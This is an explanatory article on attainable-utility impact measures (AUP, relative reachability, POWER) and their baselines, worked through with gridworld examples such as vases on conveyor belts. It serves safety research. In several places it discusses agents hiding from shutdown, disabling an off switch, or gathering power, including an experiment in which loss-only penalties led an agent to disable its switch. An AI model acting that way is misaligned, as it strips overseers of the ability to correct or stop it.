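# Impact measures based on attainable utility: how to build them, when they are well defined, and how they rank the parts of a system

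## What an attainable-utility impact measure is

An attainable-utility impact measure puts a number on how much an action, an agent or a component of a larger system matters. The number is the most reward an agent could still obtain with that action, agent or component in place, minus the most it could obtain without it. Researchers in AI safety developed the idea between 2015 and 2020, at first to keep a capable machine from changing more of the world than its task requires. The same subtraction can also be used to rank agents and machine parts by importance.

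### Rewards that leave things out

In reinforcement learning, a machine, called the agent, learns by trial which behaviour earns the most reward. Its designers specify the task with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. The function describes the task but leaves out nearly everything else the designers care about. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can quickly correct the function, but the equipment stays broken. The paper therefore treats reward-writing as a repeated game in which the designers supply a function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it. The serious mistakes in this game are the ones no later correction can undo.

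The problem gets worse as the system becomes more powerful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers the goals "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak system given the first goal will sort messages, since it can do little else. A very powerful system could also stop the spam by shutting down the internet, and it could destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient. If the reward function gives no value to the internet, an agent that gains even slightly from shutting it down will do so.

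*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) has since proved a version of this worry. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a stand-in for the true reward brings about catastrophe unless the stand-in carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. It also shows that a modest number of bits is enough for an agent of suitably limited capability to improve on the present state of affairs. Impact measures take a different approach, in which the agent keeps its capability and its incomplete reward but is penalised for what it changes.

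### States, policies and values

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. To introduce the terms with a small example, suppose the agent is a robot and its destination is a door. The short route takes two steps, and the robot knocks the vase over on the first. The longer route takes four steps and leaves the vase intact.

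| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | the situation at one moment | the robot's position, and whether the vase is whole |
| Action | a choice open to the agent in a state | step forward, turn aside, or do nothing (the "no-op") |
| Policy | a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state | "take the shortest way to the door, then stay there" |
| Reward | the number the agent collects at each step | 1 for every step that begins with the robot at the door, otherwise 0 |
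| Discount factor, γ | the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay | with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81 |

These, together with the probabilities that lead from each state and action to the next state, make up a Markov decision process. The name refers to the Markov property, which is that the present state is a sufficient summary of the past. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) singles out this property as the one that makes the rest of the theory possible. The robot's prospects depend on where it stands and on the condition of the vase, but not on how it got there.

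The value of a state, written V, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state under a stated policy π. The value of an action in a state, written Q, is the same total when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

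Here $s'$ is the next state. A robot that stays at the door collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From two steps away, the short route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and the way round is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. If the robot does nothing for one step and then takes the short route, it gets 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is the Q of the no-op.

V\*(s), where the asterisk marks the best policy, is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. In a finite process with discounting, one policy reaches this maximum in every state, so the best the agent could do from a given state is a definite number. Turner and his co-authors call that number the state's attainable utility for the given reward function. For the door reward it is 8.1, and a robot that maximises this reward breaks the vase.

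### With X and without X

Every measure in this family compares two values for the same reward function R:

$$\text{impact of } X \text{ for } R \;=\; V_R(\text{with } X) - V_R(\text{without } X)$$

A second reward function gives a reward of 1 for every time step that begins with the vase whole. If the robot steps into the vase, it gets 1 for the current time step and nothing afterwards, so the action has a Q of 1. If it does nothing, the vase can stay whole forever and the Q is 10. Stepping into the vase therefore has an impact of 1 − 10 = −9 for the vase reward and 8.1 − 7.29 = +0.81 for the door reward. An action has one impact for each reward function, so getting a single figure requires choosing a set of reward functions and a way to add up their impacts.

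In this example X was an action, and "without X" meant one step of doing nothing. X can also be the existence of an agent. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that switches on only if a signal gets through a wire, which runs through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal arrives. Because both outcomes have some probability, we can compare what to expect of the world if X happens with what to expect if it doesn't. X can also be a subsystem, such as one generator in a factory. The impact is then how much the factory's output under the best possible management would fall if the generator were gone.

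V stands for different things in these cases. Armstrong and Levinstein compare *expected* utility, which is how well a goal will in fact fare. Turner's measure compares *attainable* utility, which is how well the goal would fare if an agent took it up. Suppose an AI piles up steel behind a fence and nobody plans to build ships. Expected shipbuilding doesn't change, but attainable shipbuilding rises a great deal for whoever holds the key to the fence. An attainable-utility measure therefore registers that an agent is gathering means before anyone has used them, which is a large part of its appeal for safety.

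### Why ability and not physical change

Armstrong and Levinstein explain why an impact measure should not simply count physical changes in the world. Everything an agent does or leaves undone rearranges particles, and the rearrangements compound with time, so a count of displaced particles would give every action an enormous impact and fail to distinguish important actions from trivial ones. In their example, it matters little if the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. Chaos also lets small actions have large effects. An AI that serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter may swing a very close election, yet the breakfast should not count as high impact, since many other small events could have done the same. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that a measure should count only changes that one can predict beforehand.

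A coarser description of the world uses millions or billions of variables that are as unlike each other as possible, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is one cell, and the penalty is the largest difference, over all cells, between the cell's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI uses its own estimates. However, the designers must exclude any variable too closely tied to the AI's on/off switch, such as its own electricity consumption.

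A list of features doesn't include how much each one matters, however. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, repeats an argument in which an AI works out that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that within a billion years the planets will follow noticeably different paths. Compared with the displacement of that much mass, the death of every human is a trivial change. Weighting the features could fix this, but choosing the right weights requires exactly the knowledge that the designers failed to put into the reward function.

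In *Deducing Impact*, Alex Turner (2019) asks why people regard some events as a big deal. His answer is that an event has impact on an agent when it changes how well the agent can get what it wants. This covers three kinds of cases. Impact depends on what one values, since a traffic jam is a big deal to a commuter who is late and to hardly anyone else. It depends on where one is, since the sun exploding would matter to almost anybody on Earth, whatever their aims, but not to an alien under a distant star. It also depends on what one expected, since people who had grown up expecting the explosion would find its cancellation momentous, while everyone else already expects the sun to go on shining.

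Commenters on the follow-up post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, questioned this answer. One found it hard to state without tautology. Turner agreed that it is a tautology, but replied that almost all earlier writing on impact had started from vases and world states and never mentioned that people want to remain able to get what they want. Another commenter described a taxi driver who learns a passenger's destination, which completely changes the driver's plans even though no address is better than another. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but has not been impacted, because impact concerns how *well* one can do, not *how* one will do it. A third imagined a planet of aliens whose joys and sufferings cancel exactly, and felt that its destruction would still be a big deal. Turner did not share that feeling. Here the argument rests on introspection (Turner mentions about 20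 test readers for whom the intuitions carried over), and there is little evidence for it as a theory of what people mean by "impact".

The engineering case is stronger and does not depend on the psychology. Different goals require the same means. The equipment in Turner and colleagues' factory can make many kinds of widget, so breaking it hinders every goal that involves any of them, and spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. The goal the designers should have written down is probably among those affected. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a broad collection of goals will therefore tend to preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if the correct one is not in the collection and nobody knows what it is. This argument relies on the empirical claim that attainable utilities for different rewards rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues tested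 the claim in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares, and found that five random reward functions were enough to discourage side effects, whereas one would expect to need an enormous number if the attainable utilities were unrelated.

How well this works beyond gridworlds depends on how the states are described. Reward functions take states and actions as input, so if the description leaves out the vase, no reward function can depend on it and the measure will not register its loss. The designer still has to choose which features the states contain, but no longer has to decide how much each one is worth. The planets are less of a worry, because any discount factor noticeably below 1 gives practically no weight to an effect a billion years away. Ability can also be measured without reward functions. Empowerment, an older quantity from information theory, is the greatest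 amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future observations. Turner and colleagues set it aside because the result depends on how the actions are encoded.

### From 2015 to the present

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, sketched the main ideas in forum posts in 2015. His paper with Benjamin Levinstein is also dated 2015 and came out online in 2017. Besides the billions of features, it proposes taking a large set of utility functions and checking that knowing whether the AI is on makes little expected difference to any of them, which is much closer to the later measures. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Turner proposed attainable utility preservation the same year and developed it with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli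 in the 2019 paper, which they revised in 2020. Attainable utility preservation allows arbitrary reward functions, whereas relative reachability has, in effect, one reward function per state. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates the approach as a kind of map on which each dimension is the attainable utility for a different reward and impact is the distance travelled. Current work still draws on this literature, sometimes for other purposes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares its own baseline, a performance level for judging an agent, with the do-nothing baselines of the impact literature, which are meant to constrain behaviour.

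### A penalty and a ranking

Most of these measures were designed to be used as penalties. The agent receives its task reward minus some multiple of its measured impact, and the multiple determines which effects the task reward can justify. In the example, the short route gains the robot about 1.54 units of door reward and loses 9 units of vase value. The robot therefore walks round the vase if the penalty for each unit of lost vase value is more than about 0.17 units of door reward. Krakovna and colleagues add the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would stop it. Under a penalty of the right size, it breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large, but spares the vase because the time saved by breaking it is small.

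The other use of the measure is to search for whatever has the *most* impact. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, one of the 2015 posts, Armstrong argues that an agent is difficult to recognise by its structure, since someone could hide one in the traffic of the internet or the movements of the solar system. He proposes to take a slice of space and time and define the agent as the part of it that would be most valuable to know about, or most valuable to change. To make "valuable" precise, he imagines a second agent that only gathers resources. It reads the whole slice and may pass a limited amount of information to an active copy of itself, and whatever it chooses to pass on is what matters most. This would almost certainly include information about a powerful rival. One commenter objected that this defines powerful things rather than agents. Armstrong had already partly conceded this in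 the post, writing that the definition may pick out something that is not an agent, but that such a thing must also be very important.

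## Writing down the measure

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the best-known way to combine an action's impacts on many rewards into a single number. An example with two goals is enough to show every part of the formula.

### Two goals in a corridor

A robot stands in the middle of a corridor, with one goal two steps to its left and another two steps to its right. Each goal gives a reward of 1 when the robot first arrives, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a goal that takes n steps to reach is worth 0.9ⁿ. The robot can do nothing for one step (the no-op), step left through a door that locks behind it (action a), or step left through an open archway beside the door (action b).

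After the no-op, either goal is still two steps away, which makes three steps in all, so each goal is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Both a and b bring the robot to the left goal in two steps in all, for a value of 0.9² = 0.81. After a, the robot can never reach the right goal, so that goal is worth 0. After b, the robot can still turn round and reach the right goal in three more steps, which makes four in all, so that goal is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561.

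| Action | Left goal | Right goal | Total change from no-op | Scaled penalty | Scaled penalty, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a (locking door) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| b (archway) | 0.81 | 0.6561 | 0.1539 | 0.106 | 0.05 |

Turner and colleagues define the quantities behind the fourth and fifth columns as follows, with ∅ for the no-op:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q^*_i(s,a)-Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)\right|, \qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_i Q^*_i(s,\varnothing)$$

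$$R_{\text{AUP}}=R-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

Here R is the task reward for action a in state s, and the sums run over the auxiliary rewards, which in the corridor are the two goals. Each Q\*ᵢ is calculated using the policy that is best for reward i. The robot can't walk left and right at once, but the measure only uses how well it would do at each goal if it pursued that goal alone.

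*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the list of these values an action's attainable-utility profile. The no-op's profile is (0.729, 0.729) and a's is (0.81, 0). The penalty is the distance between the two profiles, found by adding the absolute differences in each coordinate. The absolute value bars keep gains and losses from cancelling. Without them, b's penalty would be 0.081 − 0.0729, or less than 0.01, even though b changes the robot's prospects for both goals.

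For a, the differences are 0.081 and 0.729, which sum to 0.81. Dividing by the scale, 0.729 + 0.729 = 1.458, gives 0.556. The same calculation for b gives 0.1539 / 1.458 = 0.106. The penalty weight λ converts these figures into units of task reward. If the robot's task is to reach the left goal, both routes take two steps, so without a penalty the robot has no reason to avoid the locking door. With any λ above zero, it takes the archway. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may be misspecified.

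### What the scale is for

Rewards have no natural unit. If a designer doubles every reward, or adds the same amount to the reward at every step, the best policy stays the same, but the Q-values change. Turner and colleagues show that replacing every auxiliary reward X with cX + b, where c is positive, multiplies the raw penalty by c. Each optimal Q-value becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ), and subtracting one Q-value from another cancels the added constant but not the factor c. Writing the same goals in cents instead of dollars would therefore make the penalty a hundred times larger and the agent more cautious.

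Dividing by the scale removes c. Suppose the two goals gave a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends there, instead of only once. All the values in the corridor would be ten times as large, but the scaled penalties would still be 0.556 and 0.106. The scaled penalty can be read as a share of what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing. An action that removes the ability to pursue every auxiliary goal has a scaled penalty of exactly 1, and large gains can raise the penalty above 1.

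The added constant causes more trouble, because it cancels in the penalty but not in the scale. If both goals gave an extra reward of 1 at every step in every state, each Q-value would rise by 10 and the scale would go from 1.458 to 21.458. The scaled penalty for a would fall from 0.556 to 0.038, although the robot's best policy for each goal would stay the same. Using this scale therefore assumes that the zero point of the rewards is meaningful. The scale must also be positive, and Turner and colleagues offer it only for positive auxiliary rewards.

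Their alternative is to divide by the penalty of some mild action, which cancels both the factor and the constant. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 forum post in which Turner first proposed the method, describes a device for this purpose that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when it receives a signal. At every step the agent estimates how much impact sending the signal would have, and the designers set its impact budget as a number of paperclips. An agent could cheat by increasing the impact of sending the signal, which would make everything else look small, so the post proposes penalising any action that the agent expects to have this effect. It also suggests using the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions, in case making a paperclip has more impact than it should.

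Neither scale corrects for differences in size between the auxiliary rewards. If the left goal gave a reward of 100 and the right goal a reward of 1, the scaled penalty for a would be only 0.12, because nearly all of the scale would come from the left goal, which a brings closer. Turner and colleagues limit this problem by drawing all their random rewards from the same range, 0 to 1. One could also divide each difference by that goal's own no-op value and then take the average. For action a, this gives 0.556 regardless of the size of the two rewards.

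### All changes or only losses

The last column of the table replaces each absolute difference with max(Q\*ᵢ(s,∅) − Q\*ᵢ(s,a), 0), which ignores gains. Both penalties drop by 0.056, the part that came from getting closer to the left goal. This looks like an improvement, since people generally don't object to a robot becoming better able to do something useful.

Turner and colleagues count gains anyway, because of what happens when the designers want to switch the agent off. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. Take an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step that begins with the agent switched on. If shutdown comes right after the present step, the no-op is worth 1. If the agent can hide in the factory and stay on indefinitely, hiding is worth 10. Counting only losses, hiding costs nothing, while with absolute changes the raw penalty is 9. Almost any other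 auxiliary reward gives a similar result, since an agent that is off can't pursue anything. (When the shutdown is several steps away, a comparison with a single no-op misses most of the difference, which is a problem with the baseline.)

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the penalty also applies to an agent that shuts itself down when nobody else was going to, because it gives up abilities. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to accept a coming shutdown but not to cause one. Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties that count only losses with penalties that count all changes, using a small simulated room with an off switch. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the discounted penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable the switch, and those that counted all changes did not.

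Penalizing absolute changes also discourages improvements. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine a system that, while doing its job, finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air with no downside. It should go ahead, but a penalty on every change gives it a reason not to. Penalizing only losses would remove that reason, but it would also remove the system's reason not to hide from its designers. For an agent that can resist correction, missing some improvements seems less harmful than losing that safeguard. For one that can't, such as a simple robot vacuum cleaner, a penalty on losses only is probably better.

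### Relative reachability in the same form

Relative reachability looks at first like a different kind of measure, because its definition mentions states and no rewards. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$\text{Reach}(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps the policy π takes to get from x to y. A reward that pays 1 on first arrival at y has this same optimal value, so the goal values in the corridor are already reachabilities. The measure then compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, averaging over all the states there are:

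$$d_{\text{RR}}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\left(\text{Reach}(s';y)-\text{Reach}(s;y),\,0\right)$$

Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as a weighted sum of f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)), where x ranges over "sources of value". For relative reachability, the sources are the states, and f keeps only losses. For attainable utility, the sources are arbitrary reward functions, and f takes the absolute value. The sources and f can be chosen independently, so one can also count all changes in reachability, or only losses in attainable utility. The measures match exactly only if each state's reward can be collected only once per episode, because a reward collected on every visit has a higher value than the reachability of its state.

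A simpler measure would penalize only the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject this because the penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act. A robot that has broken one of a hundred vases would then receive no further penalty for breaking the rest. Averaging over all states fixes this, since each broken vase puts more states out of reach.

If the discount factor for reachability is set to 1, the reachability of a state is the probability that the agent ever gets there if it tries. Action b then has no penalty, because the robot can still walk back to the right goal, while the penalty for action a is unchanged. A discount factor below 1 counts delay as a partial loss, so a designer who wants to penalise only what can't be undone can set it to 1.

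### Which rewards to use

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people value access to some states much more than to others, and suggest learning each state's weight from human feedback. Arbitrary rewards give the designer more freedom, which different papers have used in quite different ways.

The most direct approach is to pick the rewards by hand. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that its designers train first to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. The agent learns a Q-function for each skill, and the designers keep these Q-functions. When they later give the agent a more ambitious task, they use the Q-functions to compute a penalty for each action in proportion to how much it affects vases, cleanliness or the widget machines. The designers have to think of including vases, but they don't have to list the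 ways a vase can be harmed.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete tasks it might have to do later in the same environment. On its own, this reward would give the agent a reason to interfere with other people, for instance by stopping someone from eating the last piece of food because a future task might require it. The paper therefore drops any future task that would have become impossible under a default policy such as doing nothing.

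Random rewards take the least thought to choose. Turner and colleagues' standard experiment used thirty auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single random reward was enough for SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* instead includes every computable utility function. Each takes the agent's history of actions and observations as input and returns a number between 0 and 1. Shorter programs get more weight, so the sum over infinitely many functions stays finite. Turner proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. He argues that if an action makes the agent's own goal easier to achieve, it must make some high-scoring observation more likely than the no-op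 would, which also helps the agent achieve any other goal that gives that observation a high score. The theorem rules out an increase in ability without any penalty, but it doesn't establish how large the change in the other goal is, and that goal may have very little weight. The sum also can't be computed, so the full set serves as an ideal that a practical set approximates.

The task reward can also serve as its own auxiliary reward. With some other auxiliary set, an agent might find a way to become far better at its task without changing any measured ability. It can't do this if the measured ability is the ability to earn the task reward. However, the task reward is incomplete. The door reward of the earlier example doesn't depend on vases, so breaking one on the way to the door adds no penalty. The robot would also be penalized for walking, because its first step along the short route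 is worth 8.1 and the no-op 7.29, so ordinary progress counts as impact. This choice may restrain an agent from gathering power, but it can't prevent side effects that the task reward leaves out, which is what AUP was invented to do.

### POWER

With a whole distribution of rewards, one can also average first and compare afterwards. In 2021 Turner and four co-authors proposed a measure of this kind, called POWER, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates and criticises. The starting point is the average optimal value of a state s over rewards drawn from the distribution, E[V\*(s)]. This average has two defects. It grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, and it includes the reward for the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The final definition corrects both:

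$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. A reward of 1 at every step after the current one is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales this to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER therefore does too, and it is roughly the reward per step that the agent could secure from now on.

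In the corridor, suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends there, and the reward function is equally likely to be the left goal's or the right goal's. In the middle, both goals have a value of 8.1, so POWER is 0.9. After the locking door, the left goal's value is 9 and the right goal's is 0, so POWER falls to 0.5. After the archway, the values are 9 and 7.29, and POWER is 0.905, slightly higher than in the middle, because the left goal gains more value than the right goal loses. The AUP penalty counts both the gain and the loss, so they don't offset each other.

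Krakovna and colleagues make a similar criticism of empowerment in their paper on relative reachability. If an agent swapped a dish of sushi for a vase, its amount of control might stay the same, and the measure would miss the loss of the sushi. A measure that averages first is a good summary of how much an agent can do in general, but it does a poor job of protecting any particular thing.

The main theorem about POWER connects it to having options. For any assignment of rewards to states, the theorem compares positions across all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. If everything the agent could do from one position has a counterpart, after relabelling states, among the things it could do from another, then at least as many shuffles favour the second position as favour the first. Thorstad illustrates this with an agent that can shut down and stay in one state forever, or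 enter one of two rooms. It can move about in both rooms, but the right-hand room has two states where it can stay put and the left-hand room has only one. By this count, the right-hand room ranks above the left-hand one, and both rank above shutdown, at any discount factor.

### Why random rewards can work

Oddly, a robot can protect a vase because of rewards chosen without vases in mind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* expresses the hope that random goals can stand in for the correct one. This hope is based on the earlier point that different goals require the same means.

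Suppose, as an idealisation, that the attainable utility for each goal is a product m × gᵢ, where m is the agent's stock of some general means, such as energy or time, and gᵢ depends on the goal. An action that destroys a tenth of m lowers every attainable utility by a tenth, so the scaled penalty is 0.1 regardless of which goals are used or how many there are.

The objection is that most random rewards have nothing to do with what people value. A reward that assigns a random number to every detailed state of a room depends mostly on details such as the positions of air molecules. This matters a great deal for particular things, but the product formula shows that it doesn't matter for general means.

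Suppose an agent can move freely among N states and is so patient that travel time is irrelevant. Each auxiliary reward gives every state an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The best plan is to go to the state with the highest number and stay there, which earns N/(N + 1) per step on average. Now the agent breaks a vase and loses access to the half of the states in which the vase is whole. The best remaining state earns N/(N + 2) per step on average, a relative loss of 1/(N + 2). With 8 states, the loss is a tenth. With 2,000 states, it is about one part in 2,000, because among so many states there is nearly always another that is almost as good. The loss also doesn't depend on how valuable the vase was.

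Discounting weakens this result, since an impatient agent cares about nearby states and has fewer of them to choose from. A larger λ would give the vase more weight, but it would also increase the penalty for every gain or loss of general means, and most useful work involves some. The success in SafeLife is evidence on the other side, because its levels have far more states than a gridworld. But the random reward there was a function of a compressed description of the scene, which already involves a choice about what matters, so the reward varied with broad features of the level and not independently from state to state.

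An example from Thorstad shows how much depends on how the states are described. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and most reward functions now favour going there. Thorstad uses this to argue against the prediction that AI systems will tend to resist shutdown. The example is at least as awkward for a measure built on random rewards, since for most such rewards POWER would rise when an agent locked itself into a place where it could only count sheep. This happens because one uninteresting situation has been split into many states, and the measure counts each as an option.

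Another of Thorstad's objections is less serious for impact measures. He argues that we learn little about how a real system will behave by counting reward functions, because training doesn't produce values by shuffling them among outcomes. Someone who rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had the two numbers the other way round. This is a fair criticism of forecasts about which goals AI systems will have, but an impact measure doesn't make such a forecast. It uses the auxiliary rewards as probes, which can be useful even if no agent would ever have those rewards as goals.

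So the shared-means argument works for changes in general ability, such as an agent seizing resources or escaping shutdown, but is much weaker for specific side effects. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system's penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases, so it picks the reaction with the least waste for the output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts down the plant and a low value allows the toxic release. Random rewards would not distinguish between the two kinds of waste either. A designer can add an auxiliary reward that depends on toxicity, and the formula will include it like any other. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to specify such values well enough across all the states a system might reach.

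## Choosing what to compare with

The AUP penalty compares an action with doing nothing for one step. Other baselines are possible, and some give the agent a reason to do things unrelated to its task. Most of the literature uses one of three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest one.

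### A vase on a conveyor belt

Suppose a vase stands on a conveyor belt. If left alone, it reaches the last square after one step, then falls off and breaks on the second. In one step, a robot can either take the vase off the belt or put it back on the last square. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with the vase whole, and the discount factor is 0.9. The attainable utility for this reward is 10 while the vase is whole, even on the belt, because the robot can still save it, and 0 once the vase is broken.

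The table gives the raw penalties for three courses of action, counting both gains and losses.

| What the robot does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the vase breaks | 10 per step once it is broken | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it off | 0 | 10 per step from the second step on | 0 | 9, once |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back | 10 per step once it is broken | 10, once | 0 | 9, twice |

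With the starting state as baseline, a robot that has some other job in the room receives a penalty of 10 per step for a vase breakage it didn't cause. It can avoid the penalty by rescuing the vase, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. The same penalty would give the robot a reason to stop a person from eating lunch. Turner and colleagues add that the starting-state baseline penalises the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands. This baseline suits a world that people have already arranged as they want it and where only the agent changes anything.

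The inaction baseline removes this fault, because the vase also breaks in the world where the robot never acted. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue the vase, with a one-time reward for taking it off the belt. After the rescue, the vase is whole in the actual world and broken in the baseline, so the robot gets a penalty of 10 at every step. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the reward and the penalty soon stops. This is called *offsetting*. Using the starting state as the baseline can also cause it, whenever the task changes something that was there at the start. For example, a robot that gets a one-time reward for opening a window would have a reason to close it again.

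With stepwise inaction, the robot is penalized for each action only once, when it takes the action, and is never penalized for doing nothing. It therefore has no reason to undo its work. But this comparison can miss a *delayed effect*, as in the last row of the table, where the robot puts a whole vase on the last square of a moving belt and gets no penalty. At the moment of comparison, the vase is whole with or without the action. One step later it falls, but by then it would also fall if the robot did nothing, so there is again no difference to penalize.

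### Letting both branches run on

An inaction rollout is a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from some state onwards. To catch delayed effects, the designer runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, and compares the two. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value of a state with a weighted average of the values along its rollout:

$$RV_x(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,V_x\!\left(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\right)$$

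Here x is the auxiliary reward and $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after k no-ops. If the vase is off the belt, every value along the rollout is 10, and so is the average. If it is on the last square, the first value is 10 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The penalty for putting the vase back is 9. The penalty for taking it off is also 9 if gains count as well as losses, and 0 if only losses count.

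Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the two rollouts at a single later step, so it misses anything that happens after that step. To show why rollouts are needed, they use the example of an agent that can disable its off switch during the first two steps and has an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.9, their formulas give a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch at the first step, because after one no-op the agent could still disable it at the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 10. Rollouts need a model that predicts the results of no-ops, which the plain formula does not.

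### The Sushi and Vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in two gridworlds with conveyor belts. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish to a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt. In Vase, the agent gets 50 for taking a vase off the belt before it breaks. The episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent has time to put the vase back.

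Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes and had a perfect model of the no-op. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure the agent couldn't observe. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means interference or offsetting, and the reported scores are averages over 20 runs. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so these two worlds mostly test for harm that the penalty itself causes. Moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward in either world, so even a small penalty can change what the agent chooses. The results show the direction of each penalty's effect on the agent, but not its strength.

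The experiment crossed the three baselines with three measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, which is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, every measure did well in both worlds. Every measure also did well in Sushi with the inaction baseline and in Vase with the starting state. The remaining combinations gave mixed results:

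| Measure | Sushi, starting state | Vase, inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | good | offsets |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | good | good |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | interferes | offsets |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | interferes | offsets |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | interferes | good |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | interferes | offsets |
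| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | interferes | offsets in some runs |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | interferes | offsets |

Some of the good results have uninteresting causes. Unreachability avoids interference in Sushi only because the agent can never return to the starting state, so the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does. Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting in Vase because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize the rescue and the agent has nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that attainable utility with losses only did better than expected because the learning had not converged.

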